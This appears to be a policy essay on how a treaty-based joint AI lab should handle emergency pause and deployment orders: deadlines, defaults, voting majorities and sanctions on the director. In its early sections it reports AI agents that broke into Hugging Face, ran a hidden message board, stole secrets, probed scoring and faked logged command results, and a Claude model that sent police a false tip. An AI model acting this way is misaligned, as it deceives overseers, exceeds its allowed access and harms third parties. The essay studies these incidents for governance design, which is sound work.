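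Those facts would have justified keeping the models off, but the account was incomplete. OpenAI's first statement described the agents as looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. The statement also left out the agents' message board, although the day before, OpenAI's staff had disabled 311 storage areas used for it. A council relying on public statements would therefore have known less than the lab's engineers.

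By day 14 (2 August), OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had published a reconstruction of the attack, which ran to 23 pages when printed (Fortune, 2026). The outside investigators had spent two days at OpenAI but were unsure how the company had chosen the records it gave them. OpenAI later estimated that those records covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

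By day 30, 18 August, the investigators had nearly all the records and had discovered that agents had faked the recorded results of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments, but a council would want to know about them before relying on the logs. With a 30-day deadline, the council would have voted a day before the investigators finished their main draft and eight days before they published.

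Better preparation could have saved some of this time. OpenAI and METR did not agree on terms until day 10, and the investigators spent six days on site. Much of the remaining time went on writing, waiting for comments and negotiating what OpenAI could redact. A treaty could give investigators access from the first day, but OpenAI said in early August that it would need substantial time to assemble a complete set of records.

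The lab would also need suitable tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Wijk and colleagues had far more to read and delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

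Much smaller incidents can take longer to come to light. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

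Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the tip would not have required an emergency order. But a council deciding in August whether to restrict that model's web access would have voted without knowing about the tip. No practical deadline leaves time for every fact to emerge, so a treaty should let members reopen a decision when important new evidence appears.

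### When the counting starts

Suppose the director pauses a training run on a Friday, tells the member states on Monday and gives them the logs the following Friday. A seven-day deadline ends 7 days after the pause if it runs from the order, 10 days after if it runs from the notice, and 14 days after if it runs from when the states receive the logs.

A director could gain time under either of the last two rules by being slow. Complete evidence is an especially poor starting point because members can always argue about whether they have all of it. In the OpenAI case, a deadline counted from complete evidence would not have started running until mid-August. Counting from the order seems safer. Under a continuation rule, the director has less reason to inform the states quickly, so the treaty could end any order that the director fails to report to them within, say, 12 hours.

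An automatic monitor may stop the model instead of the director. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If a joint lab's monitor does this and the director then keeps the model off, the states' deadline should run from the automatic stop. Otherwise the director could leave the model off for weeks and claim never to have issued an order.

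Orders also tend to grow. OpenAI started stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked them entirely the next day. It had shut down work with the main model's family by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. With a single three-day deadline from 19 July, the council would have voted before OpenAI imposed some of the widest restrictions. A separate full procedure for each step would have given delegates a confusing series of deadlines. One solution is to hold a quick vote on each significant extension, then one final vote on them all.

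### Making sure a vote can happen

If only the chair can convene the council, a chair can let the deadline pass by not calling a meeting. The director's notice could instead convene the council automatically, at a time fixed by the treaty, and any three members could move the meeting earlier. The treaty should count calendar days, not working days, because emergencies can happen on weekends. The Hugging Face break-in began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alert came on a Sunday.

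A quorum, like a minimum turnout, would let members prevent a vote by staying away. A treaty that requires a fixed number of votes, such as eight of 15, does not need a quorum, because at least that many members must attend for a decision to pass.

Remote voting makes it easier to assemble those eight votes, but holding it over the lab's own network would be risky. During the July break-in, agents obtained keys to Hugging Face's private network and internal messaging system. An intruder with similar access to a lab could read the delegates' discussions and perhaps interfere with their votes. Governments could use a separate secure system and confirm each vote by telephone with a registrar who does not report to the director. The evidence can stay at the lab, where each state's technical staff can read it and brief their government.

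If too few delegates can communicate, the default would apply as it would after any other failure to decide. The treaty could pause the deadline while the registrar certifies that fewer than eight delegates are reachable. The pause also needs a limit, perhaps ten days, because an order could otherwise run indefinitely without any state's approval.

### Reasons for a short deadline and a long one

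The main reason for a short deadline is that the order rests on one person's judgement until the council votes. With a thirty-day deadline and no earlier chance to revoke, a director could cut ministries off from a model for a month without any state's consent.

The speed of AI incidents sometimes justifies letting the director act alone, but not for long. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between OpenAI's alert and its first steps to stop the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took over a machine in OpenAI's research network. No council of 15 governments could have met, read the evidence and voted in time. But if an order stops the agents, the states can take a few days to make the next decision.

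Governments have their own reasons to want more time. A foreign ministry may need to consult defence officials, regulators and companies before instructing its delegate. Some of the evidence will also describe unrepaired security weaknesses, so delegates may need clearance to read it. Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations from its October report partly to avoid exposing such weaknesses. States can prepare for both problems by clearing delegates and deputies in advance and giving them standing instructions for common emergencies.

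They can do less to shorten the investigation. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full inquiry into an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. This suggests giving states more than one deadline.

### A deadline in stages

The numbers below are illustrative. The last column applies them to a pause ordered on 19 July.

| Stage | Time since the order | What happens | July example |
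|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 hours | Members receive the order, the reasons for it and a list of what nobody knows yet | 20 July |
| First vote | 3 days | The council decides whether to keep the order while investigators work | 22 July |
| Interim report | 14 days | Investigators report the facts so far and what records they still lack | 2 August |
| Technical report | 35 days | Investigators explain what happened and assess the proposed fixes | 23 August |
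| Full vote | 42 days | The council decides whether the order should continue | 30 August |

These dates suit the Hugging Face case because they allow for the time that investigation took. A simpler incident might need only a week, so the council should be able to hold the full vote early. If the technical report is late, the vote should still go ahead unless the council itself grants an extension. If a late report automatically delayed the vote, whoever writes it could prolong the order by not finishing it.

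At the first vote, states should decide only whether the danger is credible enough to justify waiting for more facts. That would have been easy to decide on 22 July but much harder on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff had by then seen agents probing an internal network but knew of no harm to anyone outside. A pause then might have prevented the break-in, but states would not have had the best evidence that the pause was necessary. A director who acts early will often have a weak case, so a demanding standard at the first vote would encourage directors to wait.

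At the second vote, the council could then consider the fixes as well as the danger. Under its agreed terms, the outside investigation of OpenAI did not assess whether the company's safeguards or planned fixes were effective. A council would need to assess both before a restart, so the council, rather than the director, should set the investigators' questions.

Staging the decision makes an order more likely to fail under the lapse rule, because the order must survive every vote. In the earlier voting model, an order that needs eight votes for confirmation survives one vote half the time, so it would survive two independent votes only a quarter of the time. If the technical report persuaded every abstaining state to take a side, splitting two to one in favour, the chance of surviving both votes would be about 46 per cent. Most of the risk would then come from the first vote, when many delegates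 still lack instructions.

Lowering the threshold for the first vote to six would raise the combined chance to about 77 per cent, but six states could then keep a model off for six weeks against the wishes of the other nine. All these two-vote figures are probably too low, because many governments would vote the same way twice. Under a continuation rule, the same order would have about a 97 per cent chance of surviving two opportunities for eight members to revoke it, so staging would do little to reduce its chance of surviving.

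A government that votes for the order on day three may also find it awkward to change its mind on day 42. The treaty could make this easier by stating that the first vote approves only the wait and that the director may not cite it as approval of the order.

### Stopping a lapsed order from coming back

Any deadline achieves little if the director can reissue the same order the next day, as Italian governments did with their decrees. A treaty can guard against this by requiring new facts for a repeat order, limiting the total time that orders may last, or giving the council alone the power to renew them, though each method has a weakness.

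If reissue requires new facts, somebody has to decide what counts as new. When OpenAI's leaders handled the outage in early July, another team had known about the agents' messages since May. A sensible test would be whether the council had the information when it last considered the order. The council could still act on a fact the director had withheld, but the director should not be able to use that fact to justify acting alone.

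A limit on total duration is easier to apply. The treaty might allow a director 14 days of unapproved orders a year against any one model or system, whatever reasons the director gives. Rewording an order should not restart the count, and withdrawing one just before a vote should not restore the days already used. But a second, real emergency may arise after the director has used up the allowance.

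Letting only the council issue a new order after one lapses respects the states' decision best, but it can leave the lab defenceless for several hours. Suppose a director had paused the tests on 27 June and the council had let the pause lapse three days later. On 19 July, while agents were taking over the lab's machines, the director would have needed eight votes to pause the tests again.

The methods work better together. The director could still stop a model for 24 hours on facts the council has not seen, even after an earlier order has lapsed or the yearly allowance has run out. Each stop would automatically convene the council, and only the council could extend it. The registrar could check within those 24 hours whether the facts were new, and lift the stop if they were not. If the earlier order lapsed only because delegates could not communicate, the director could reissue it once without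 new facts, to last until the council can meet, because no state would have had a chance to judge it.

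## Should the default and the majority depend on what the order does?

The staged timetable gives a pause and a deployment the same dates, although mistakes about them can do very different amounts of harm. If a justified pause lapses, a dangerous model runs again, while an unjustified pause that continues mostly delays the lab's work. With a deployment, the worse mistake is usually to let it continue, because an unapproved model may do damage that nobody can undo. On this view, the default should depend on what the order does, so that if the council does not act, halting orders stay in force and enabling orders lapse.

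### The cost of being wrong

Suppose the council has failed to decide. Let p be the probability that the order is justified, L the harm if a justified order lapses, and C the harm if an unjustified one continues. The expected harm is pL if the order lapses and (1 − p)C if it stands. Keeping the order is therefore better when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, that is, when p exceeds C/(C + L).

Suppose a pause has a 0.7 chance of being justified (p). Measured in the same units, the loss is 100 if a justified pause lapses (L) and 20 if an unjustified one continues (C). The expected loss is then 70 from lapse and 6 from continuation. For a deployment with the same p but L = 10 and C = 200, the expected loss is 7 from lapse and 60 from continuation. The pause would be worth keeping even if the chance that it was justified were only one in five, while the deployment would be worth keeping only if that chance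 were above 95 per cent.

American courts face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a trial settles the dispute. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor, which wanted to keep the contract until the trial. Judge Richard Posner gave a formula for deciding such requests. The judge multiplies the harm from wrongly refusing the injunction by the chance that refusing is wrong, does the same for granting it, and chooses the option with the smaller result. This is the same inequality as pL > (1 − p)C.

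Posner admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on these factors, and offered the formula only as a way to organise their thinking. Some colleagues still disliked it. Judge Will, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, wrote that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional tests. Treaty drafters have a harder job than either judge because they must choose a default before any order is given, so they can only estimate p, L and C for a whole class of orders.

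The default applies only when the council fails to decide, so p should be the probability that an order is justified given that silence. Silence may itself be evidence about the order. Suppose the council fails to decide on 20 per cent of justified orders but on 40 per cent of unjustified ones, because weak evidence leaves more governments unsure. If 70 per cent of all orders are justified, only 54 per cent of those left undecided are. Keeping the pause would still be better, with an expected loss of about 9, compared with 54 for letting it lapse.

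The default also affects what governments' silence suggests about an order. A government that likes the pause can do nothing under a continuation rule, whereas one that dislikes it can do nothing under a lapse rule. An order that meets with silence is therefore probably better, on average, under the continuation rule.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The figures for the pause are based on the assumption that stopping does little harm, which isn't always true. If the director disconnects a model that is defending electricity networks during an attack, C might be 200 instead of 20. With L still at 100, the expected harm would be 70 under lapse and 60 under continuation, so the two defaults would be almost equally bad. At C = 400, lapse would be the better default.

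A long pause can also let a rival lab pull ahead, and a less careful rival might create more danger than the pause prevents. This loss occurs whether or not the pause was justified, so it affects both sides of the comparison. If the member states lose 40 from the rival's gain, C rises from 20 to 60, and L falls from 100 to 60 because letting a justified pause lapse would avoid that loss. The expected losses are 42 for lapse and 18 for continuation, so the pause is still worth keeping, but by a much smaller margin.

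The tin and rubber agreements let halts lapse, after which the buffer stock could start spending again. Their drafters evidently thought an unnecessary halt the worse mistake. In a lab, however, a lapse would mean restarting a model that the director thought dangerous. Founders could reduce the harm by specifying a more cautious restart, such as letting training resume only on machines cut off from outside networks. If this cut L from 100 to 15, the loss would be 10.5 under lapse and 6 under continuation, and the choice of default would matter far less.

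The costs also change as a pause goes on. Suppose that if a danger is real, each week of investigation has a 30 per cent chance of finding proof of it. If the engineers find nothing, the probability that it is real, p, falls from 0.7 to about 0.36 after four weeks and 0.16 after seven. With L = 100 and C = 20 for each further period, after the seventh week the pause is no longer worth keeping by default. If C grows because customers are leaving, that point comes sooner.

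This is a reason to let a halting order stand at first and lapse later unless states confirm it. The reason is weaker if the model may be hiding evidence, because a search that finds nothing is then less informative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had faked some of their recorded results, and investigators took weeks to discover this.

### Who decides what kind of order it is?

States may accept the formula and still disagree about an order, because much of L may come from a small chance of something terrible. A government that sees a one-in-100 chance of a disaster it scores at 10,000 gets an L of 100. Another that puts the chance at one in 10,000 gets an L of 1 and would let the pause lapse. If the treaty required the council to apply the formula after each order, the states would argue about the numbers, so the founders have to turn their estimates into fixed categories beforehand.

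Fixed categories give the director a reason to choose whichever label is convenient. An order to switch off a monitoring system could be described as stopping something, but it lets the monitored model do more. It would be better to classify an order as enabling if it lets any model do something the lab's rules would otherwise forbid, however the order is worded. The registrar who certifies votes could apply this test within hours, and eight members could overrule the registrar.

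Withdrawing a pause needs its own rule, because it restarts a run that the director recently called dangerous. The Test-Ban Treaty, in the text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, covers a similar situation. If inspectors recommend ending an inspection early, it ends unless two-thirds of the Executive Council (34 of 51 members) object within 72 hours. A lab could also give its members 72 hours to object before a pause ends, but less than two-thirds of them should be enough to keep the pause in place, because restarting a dangerous model could do more harm than ending an inspection early.

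The EU's committee rules vary the default by subject. Under *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), the Commission may usually adopt a draft measure if the committee of national officials reaches no opinion. It may not do so at that stage if the measure concerns taxation, financial services, or the health or safety of people, animals or plants. This exception can delay the restriction of a risky pesticide already in use as well as the approval of a new one, so a lab should classify orders by their effect, not their subject.

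The EU's experience also suggests that the default will decide most orders that states seriously dispute. When proposing reforms to the committee rules, the European Commission noted that member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising genetically modified crops and foods, either in the first committee or on appeal. In 2018 the appeal committee considered 12 drafts on health and consumer policy and gave no opinion on any, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The Commission then adopted 11. If a lab's founders choose the wrong default for a contentious kind of order, later votes may rarely correct the mistake.

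### Permissions that stand

European and international law both contain permissions that stand if nobody objects, which counts against treating every enabling order alike. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces such a rule from the EU's AI Act. For exceptional reasons such as public security, a national authority can authorise a high-risk AI system before it has passed the usual assessment. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. Under the same Act, a national ban also stands if nobody objects.

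The formula can explain this. The authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's main requirements, so p should be high, and the permission lasts only during the assessment, which limits C. A joint lab's untested frontier model would have a lower p and probably a much higher C.

In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can use the system first and request authorisation during or after use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Discarding the output is a sensible precaution if it is a list of suspects, but it would be a bad rule for a model that had spent three days repairing security flaws, because the flaws would come back. A lab's treaty could require engineers to check such work instead of deleting it.

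Prior agreement can also justify letting a permission stand unless someone objects. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea normally requires a coastal state's consent for research in its waters beyond the territorial sea. But if the state belongs to an international organisation and approved the organisation's detailed project, the project counts as authorised if the state doesn't object within four months. A council could likewise approve a particular defensive use of a model in advance. An order within those limits could then stand unless states revoked it, because they would already have judged most of the risk.

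### How many votes?

The harm each mistake would do should affect the required majority as well as the default. Suppose each of the 15 members reads the evidence independently, votes honestly, and is right 60 per cent of the time. A vote for the order then multiplies the odds that it is justified by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote against divides them by 1.5.

With p = 0.7, the odds start at 7 to 3, or about 2.33. If y members vote in favour and the rest against, the odds become 2.33 × 1.5^(2y − 15). Keeping the order is better when the odds exceed C/L, which is 0.2 for the pause and 20 for the deployment. Keeping the pause therefore requires five votes in favour, and keeping the deployment requires 11. By the matching formula for the two defaults, these rules are equivalent to requiring 11 votes to revoke the pause and five to revoke the deployment.

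These numbers depend heavily on how well members judge. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, the pause needs two votes and the deployment 13, because each vote is weaker evidence and the harm from a wrong decision matters more. Governments that all rely on the same technical report will tend to make the same mistakes, which has a similar effect. Founders may reject the result anyway, because ten governments are unlikely to accept for long that five others can keep their lab shut, even if the calculation is sound. Requiring eight votes to confirm or extend a pause and ten to confirm a deployment may be a more durable compromise.

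Under the model, extensions should also need more votes than confirmations, because the evidence for the pause weakens as the engineers search and find nothing. If they have found nothing after four weeks, the pause needs seven votes in favour instead of five, and after seven weeks it needs eight. This resembles Ackerman's escalator, but it starts well below a majority, and Ackerman wanted his to restrain frightened majorities.

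One council can use different majorities for different decisions. OPCW's *Executive Council* lists three for the chemical weapons council, though in practice that council has generally sought consensus. A lab's council with the same habit might still be negotiating when a 72-hour deadline passed, so its members would have to get used to voting.

The choice between counting all members and counting only those that vote depends partly on what a silent state probably thinks. When an EU committee votes in writing, it counts any member that neither opposes the draft nor explicitly abstains as agreeing. Normally any member can also stop the written vote and ask for a meeting. A lab could use this rule for halting orders. A delegate still waiting for instructions would then count in favour of the pause, but a government that wanted to withhold support could abstain openly. For enabling orders, only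 a vote in favour should count.

Weighted votes can make one member's opinion more important than the default. In Forethought's proposed project, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes. If a simple majority could confirm or revoke an order, the default would matter only when the United States didn't vote. If both decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the other members could make neither without the United States. It could then end an order under the lapse rule by refusing to confirm it, or preserve one under the continuation rule by refusing to revoke it. A lab that allocates votes by investment might therefore use equal votes for emergency orders, although its largest investor may refuse.

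Vetoes are easiest to defend when members are voting to confirm an enabling order, because blocking the order leaves the ordinary safety rules in place. Even then, with 15 members, vetoes would make the power to issue such orders almost useless. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a deployment, all 15 would agree only about one time in five. A reverse veto would be worse, because a single member could use it to keep an unapproved model running.

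### Members with something at stake

A state that has been using stolen weights in its own AI programme probably shouldn't vote on whether the lab may cut off its access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote on a challenge inspection, and the Test-Ban Treaty lets them speak but not vote.

Excluding a member has the same effect on the count as making it abstain, so exclusion favours the default unless the threshold changes. If both states in a chemical weapons dispute sit on the 41-member council, the other 39 still appear to need 31 votes to stop the inspection, so any nine of them can let it go ahead. If a lab excluded three of its 15 members but still required eight votes, the threshold would rise from a simple majority to two-thirds of the remaining 12. The lab's treaty should instead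 require seven of the 12, a majority of those allowed to vote.

Deciding which states count as interested is harder. An inspection mainly concerns two countries, but every member of a joint lab loses something when training stops. If having money at stake were enough to disqualify a state, no member could vote. The founders could exclude only a state whose own conduct is in question, or one that stands to gain or lose something the other members don't share. The state hosting the computers is a difficult case because it may have a great deal to lose, but the lab also needs its police and electricity, and a host without a vote might be less willing to help.

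Exclusion can be abused as well. If a majority of the council could declare a member interested, it could remove its opponents before a close vote. A director could also exclude opponents by writing an order that names facilities in three hostile states. It would be safer for the treaty to list the grounds for exclusion, for the registrar to apply them, and for excluded states to keep the right to see the evidence and speak.

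### Three clauses and one order

The three clauses below use the first and last dates from the staged timetable.

- Pure lapse: an emergency order ends on day 3 unless eight members vote to confirm it, and on day 42 unless eight vote to extend it.
- Pure continuation: an emergency order stays in force until eight members vote to revoke it. The council must hold a vote on day 3 and another on day 42.
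- Mixed: a halting order stays in force until eight members vote to revoke it, but ends on day 42 unless eight vote to extend it. An enabling order ends on day 3 unless ten members vote to confirm it, and on day 42 unless ten vote to extend it. Six members can revoke an enabling order at any time. If an order does both things, each part follows its own rule, or the enabling rule if nobody can separate them.

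Suppose an intruder has taken control of some copies of the lab's deployed model. The director issues one order that both cuts the model off from all outside networks and deploys a new, unapproved model to search the member states' electricity networks for anything the intruder has left there.

On day 3, seven states support the disconnection, three oppose it and five don't vote. Eight support the deployment, five oppose it and two don't vote. By day 42, investigators have found little and opinion has shifted. If the disconnection is still in force, six states now support it, seven oppose it and two don't vote. If the deployment is still in force, seven support it, seven oppose it and one doesn't vote.

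| Clause | Disconnection, day 3 | Deployment, day 3 | Disconnection, day 42 | Deployment, day 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure lapse | Ends | Stands | Already over | Ends |
| Pure continuation | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Mixed | Stands | Ends | Ends | Already over |

On day 3, the pure lapse clause has the strangest result, because the model that the intruder may control goes back online while the untested one keeps running. Pure continuation leaves both parts of the order in force after six weeks, although neither has majority support. The mixed clause keeps the disconnection while investigators work, and ends the deployment early because too few states support it.

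With the earlier values of p, L and C, the day 3 results for the two parts have a combined expected cost of 130 under pure lapse, 66 under pure continuation and 13 under the mixed clause. But the votes and costs in this example both favour the mixed clause. If ten states had supported each part on both dates, all three clauses would have kept the whole order in force.

Different values of C and L would also change the ranking. If the disconnected model had been protecting hospitals, so that C for the disconnection was 400, the expected costs would be 130 for pure lapse, 180 for pure continuation and 127 for the mixed clause, making the mixed clause only slightly better than pure lapse. If instead the intruder was about to shut down the electricity grid and only the new model could stop it, L for the deployment might be 500. The expected cost of the mixed clause would then be 356, compared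 with 130 for pure lapse and 66 for pure continuation, because the mixed clause would withdraw the defence on day 3 even though eight states wanted to keep it.

Approving some defensive deployments in advance would reduce that risk, but only for attacks that the council had foreseen and models it had been able to test. A simpler option for founders who doubt that anyone can sort orders reliably is to let the director issue only halting orders, which stand for 42 days unless states revoke them, and leave every deployment to the council. The registrar would still have to reject orders that look like halts but in effect permit something, such as an order to switch off a monitor, and the lab could not use an unapproved model against an attack until enough delegates had voted.

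## What happens to the director when states refuse to ratify?

In the last example, the mixed clause ended a deployment that eight states supported and five opposed, and a disconnection that six supported and seven opposed. Neither result shows that most of the council thought the director was wrong. A treaty that penalised the director whenever an order ended would hold the director responsible for delegates' absences and a high voting threshold.

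Drafters can avoid this by defining a refusal as eight or more votes against the order. By that definition, the council refused neither order. The definition matters most for enabling orders, because the mixed clause lets six members revoke such an order even if the other nine support it.

A clear refusal doesn't show that the director behaved badly either. Suppose three separate monitors report that a model is copying itself, the director pauses it, and engineers discover the next day that a faulty update set off all three alarms. There was no danger, so the order was mistaken, but any careful director would have given it. An order is unreasonable only if no careful director with the same information would have given it. By the time the states vote, they usually know more than the director did, so their vote mostly shows whether they want the order to continue.

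### Ended from today, or void from the start?

After a refusal, lawyers will ask when the order stopped being valid. Under Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1985), a vote by either house of Parliament against an emergency declaration revokes it from the day of the vote. Orders made under it end at the same time, as the Attorney General of Canada's *Mémoire sur la requête en radiation* (2022) explains. Italy's constitution retroactively cancels a decree that parliament does not convert into law.

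The Canadian rule suits a lab better. If a refusal made a pause void from the start, a supplier whose deliveries the lab had suspended could sue as if the lab had never had a reason to suspend them. Ending the order from the day of the vote leaves earlier acts valid, and the treaty can still provide compensation for people who lost money. The Canadian Act combines compensation with protection from personal liability, according to Department of Justice Canada.

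But a refusal should apply retroactively in one respect. Suppose the director ordered the lab to give one member state a copy of a model's weights to defend its electricity grid. If the order merely ended on the day of the vote, that state might argue that it had acquired the copy lawfully and could keep it. The treaty should therefore provide that a refusal ends any right to keep or use anything received under the order.

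Engineers can withdraw access keys, delete copies they control and reconnect customers, but they can't recover stolen weights, make a model's operators forget the secrets it found or restore the three weeks of access a member state lost. Some reversals also take time. Reconnecting a model right after the vote would be reckless if an intruder may still control it, so the council could allow up to 72 hours for a cautious restart, with the registrar checking that the director doesn't use the delay to prolong the order.

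### The people who obeyed

Staff have to follow an order before they know how 15 governments will vote on it. The American Defense Production Act, in the text on GovInfo, protects people from damages and penalties for complying with an order under the Act, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. The Act's emergency economic powers have an expiry date, but govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* shows that this protection does not, so a contractor who obeyed an order remains protected after the powers expire.

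An American naval captain, George Little, had no such protection. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the president to order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President Adams also ordered the navy to seize ships coming from French ports, and Little captured one, the *Flying Fish*, which was sailing under a Danish flag. In 1804 the Supreme Court made Little pay damages, because a presidential order could not authorise what Congress had not. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), an article on whether officials may ever break the law in an emergency, describes the case.

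An engineer at a joint lab is even less likely than a naval captain to know where a superior's powers end. The treaty should protect anyone who follows an order in good faith, unless the order is obviously unlawful, such as an instruction to falsify logs or lock delegates out of a vote.

### Consequences short of dismissal

Under the mildest option, a refusal ends the order and changes nothing else. This gives the director the most freedom to act early on weak evidence. But states can penalise a director even if no rule provides for it. If the director's term is renewable, governments that lost money during a pause can quietly vote for someone else. Founders who want no penalty for honest mistakes might therefore choose a single, longer, non-renewable term.

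Requiring the director to explain themselves would add little burden. Within a week of a refusal, the director could give every member state a written account of what they knew, when they knew it and what they would do differently. Britain's home secretary, Herbert Morrison, had to do something similar in 1944 after failing to put wartime fire service regulations before Parliament. He expressed "deep and sincere regret" in Parliament for a serious error (Hansard, 1944) and kept his job.

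The council could also take away the emergency power while leaving the director in charge of everything else. This fits a director who runs the lab well but panics. Leaving nobody with the power would be dangerous, so it should pass to a deputy the council has already approved. The director could get the power back by a vote of eight members, or automatically after six months.

### Why a refusal should not dismiss anyone automatically

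Requiring the director to resign whenever states refuse to ratify an order can protect bad orders, even though it sounds like the strictest rule. Suppose nine of 15 states want to end a pause, but three of those nine think the director is otherwise excellent and fear a long fight over a successor. Those three may vote to keep the pause so that the director stays. Only six states then vote against it, so it survives under either default. Conversely, states that want a new director for unrelated reasons are tempted to vote down an order they believe is necessary.

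If removing the director takes a separate vote, governments can reject an order and still keep the director. South Korea's National Assembly ended martial law in one vote and impeached the president in another. MIRI's draft treaty also keeps recall separate. A lab's council might require ten votes to remove a director, so that the eight states that had just refused an order would need to persuade two others to dismiss the director who issued it.

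### The removal of José Bustani

The best-known removal of the head of an international organisation took place at the OPCW in 2002. It had nothing to do with an emergency order, but it shows how states can remove a director and what a court may do about it afterwards. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* sets out the events. (The ILO is the International Labour Organization, whose tribunal also hears employment disputes from many other international bodies.)

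José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation, to run until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, citing poor financial management, a lack of transparency and low staff morale. Bustani answered the charges and blamed political pressure. He and the US government also disagreed over how to deal with Iraq's alleged chemical weapons.

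On 21 March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

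The two bodies counted abstentions differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and the motion there won 48 of 55, or 87 per cent. Those 48 states were slightly fewer than half of the 98 that voted or abstained. The March motion in the Executive Council would also have passed, with 77 per cent, if the Council had counted only votes cast. A lab that requires ten votes of 15 to remove its director should therefore make sure that no other body can do so under a rule that is easier to meet.

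Bustani took the case to the tribunal, where the OPCW argued that he was not a staff member, that his dismissal was political and that he had skipped the internal appeal. The tribunal rejected all three arguments. It held that a director-general is an international civil servant, and that ending one person's appointment is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. It also excused the skipped appeal, because Bustani would have had to bring it before a body set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final decision.

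The tribunal accepted that the states had convened the special session properly. It objected that their decision referred only to a "lack of confidence" and that Bustani had no chance to defend himself before an independent body. It called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for the organisations as well as the officials. Fixed terms protect that independence, because officials would be open to pressure from governments if states could end a term whenever they liked. The tribunal allowed that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify removal, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body.

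The tribunal set Bustani's dismissal aside as unlawful in July 2003. He had not asked for his job back, so the states kept the new Director-General they wanted, Rogelio Pfirter, who had been in office for a year. The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less what it had already paid him on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries.

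### How far does the judgment reach?

A removal clause could change the result. Bustani argued that the convention gave the Conference power to appoint him but not to dismiss him, and the tribunal decided the case without settling what an explicit power of dismissal would have allowed. It is also unclear how much weight other tribunals would give its reasoning. *Casenote*, an article on the case, notes that the head of an organisation is an employee but also has a wider role. The tribunal treated Bustani mainly as an employee. A lab director who can shut down systems that 15 governments use is less like an ordinary employee than he was, and states could argue that they need more freedom to remove the director.

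Founders probably can't avoid the effect of the judgment by putting a harsh rule in the lab's staff regulations. A report for the Council of Europe's administrative tribunal argues that general legal principles outrank the rules an organisation makes for itself. The founding treaty has a higher status than those rules, so the grounds for removal and the director's right to a hearing belong there. Even then, a tribunal might object to a clause that let states dismiss the director without giving reasons.

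Bustani's case also suggests that a large member can put pressure on a director it doesn't formally control. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. A state that pays for half of a joint lab could make the same threat after the director orders an expensive pause, whatever majority the removal clause requires.

### Personal liability and Gross's model

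Making the director pay for the damage would be the harshest consequence. A needless pause could cost the lab hundreds of millions, far more than almost anyone could pay, so liability for honest mistakes would mostly discourage qualified people from taking the job. National courts might not hear the claim, because treaties usually give international officials immunity for official acts. States could waive immunity for bribery, deliberate falsification of evidence or orders given for private profit.

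Gross, a law professor, gives personal risk a larger role. He argues against relying on ordinary law in a catastrophe, because governments won't follow it strictly, and against stretching the law to fit, because the stretched version remains afterwards. In his "extra-legal measures" model, an official who sees no lawful way to prevent a disaster breaks the law, admits it openly and asks the public to ratify what they did.

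Gross's example is a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping centre and won't say where. He would keep the legal ban on torture absolute, but he expects the police to use torture anyway and wants them to face the public's judgement afterwards. If the public refuses to ratify, the official may have to resign, stand trial or pay damages. If it ratifies, the legislature can pass a law to protect the official, or voters can re-elect the person responsible. Ratification does not have to make the act lawful. Captain Little's seizure, for example, remained illegal even after Congress repaid him.

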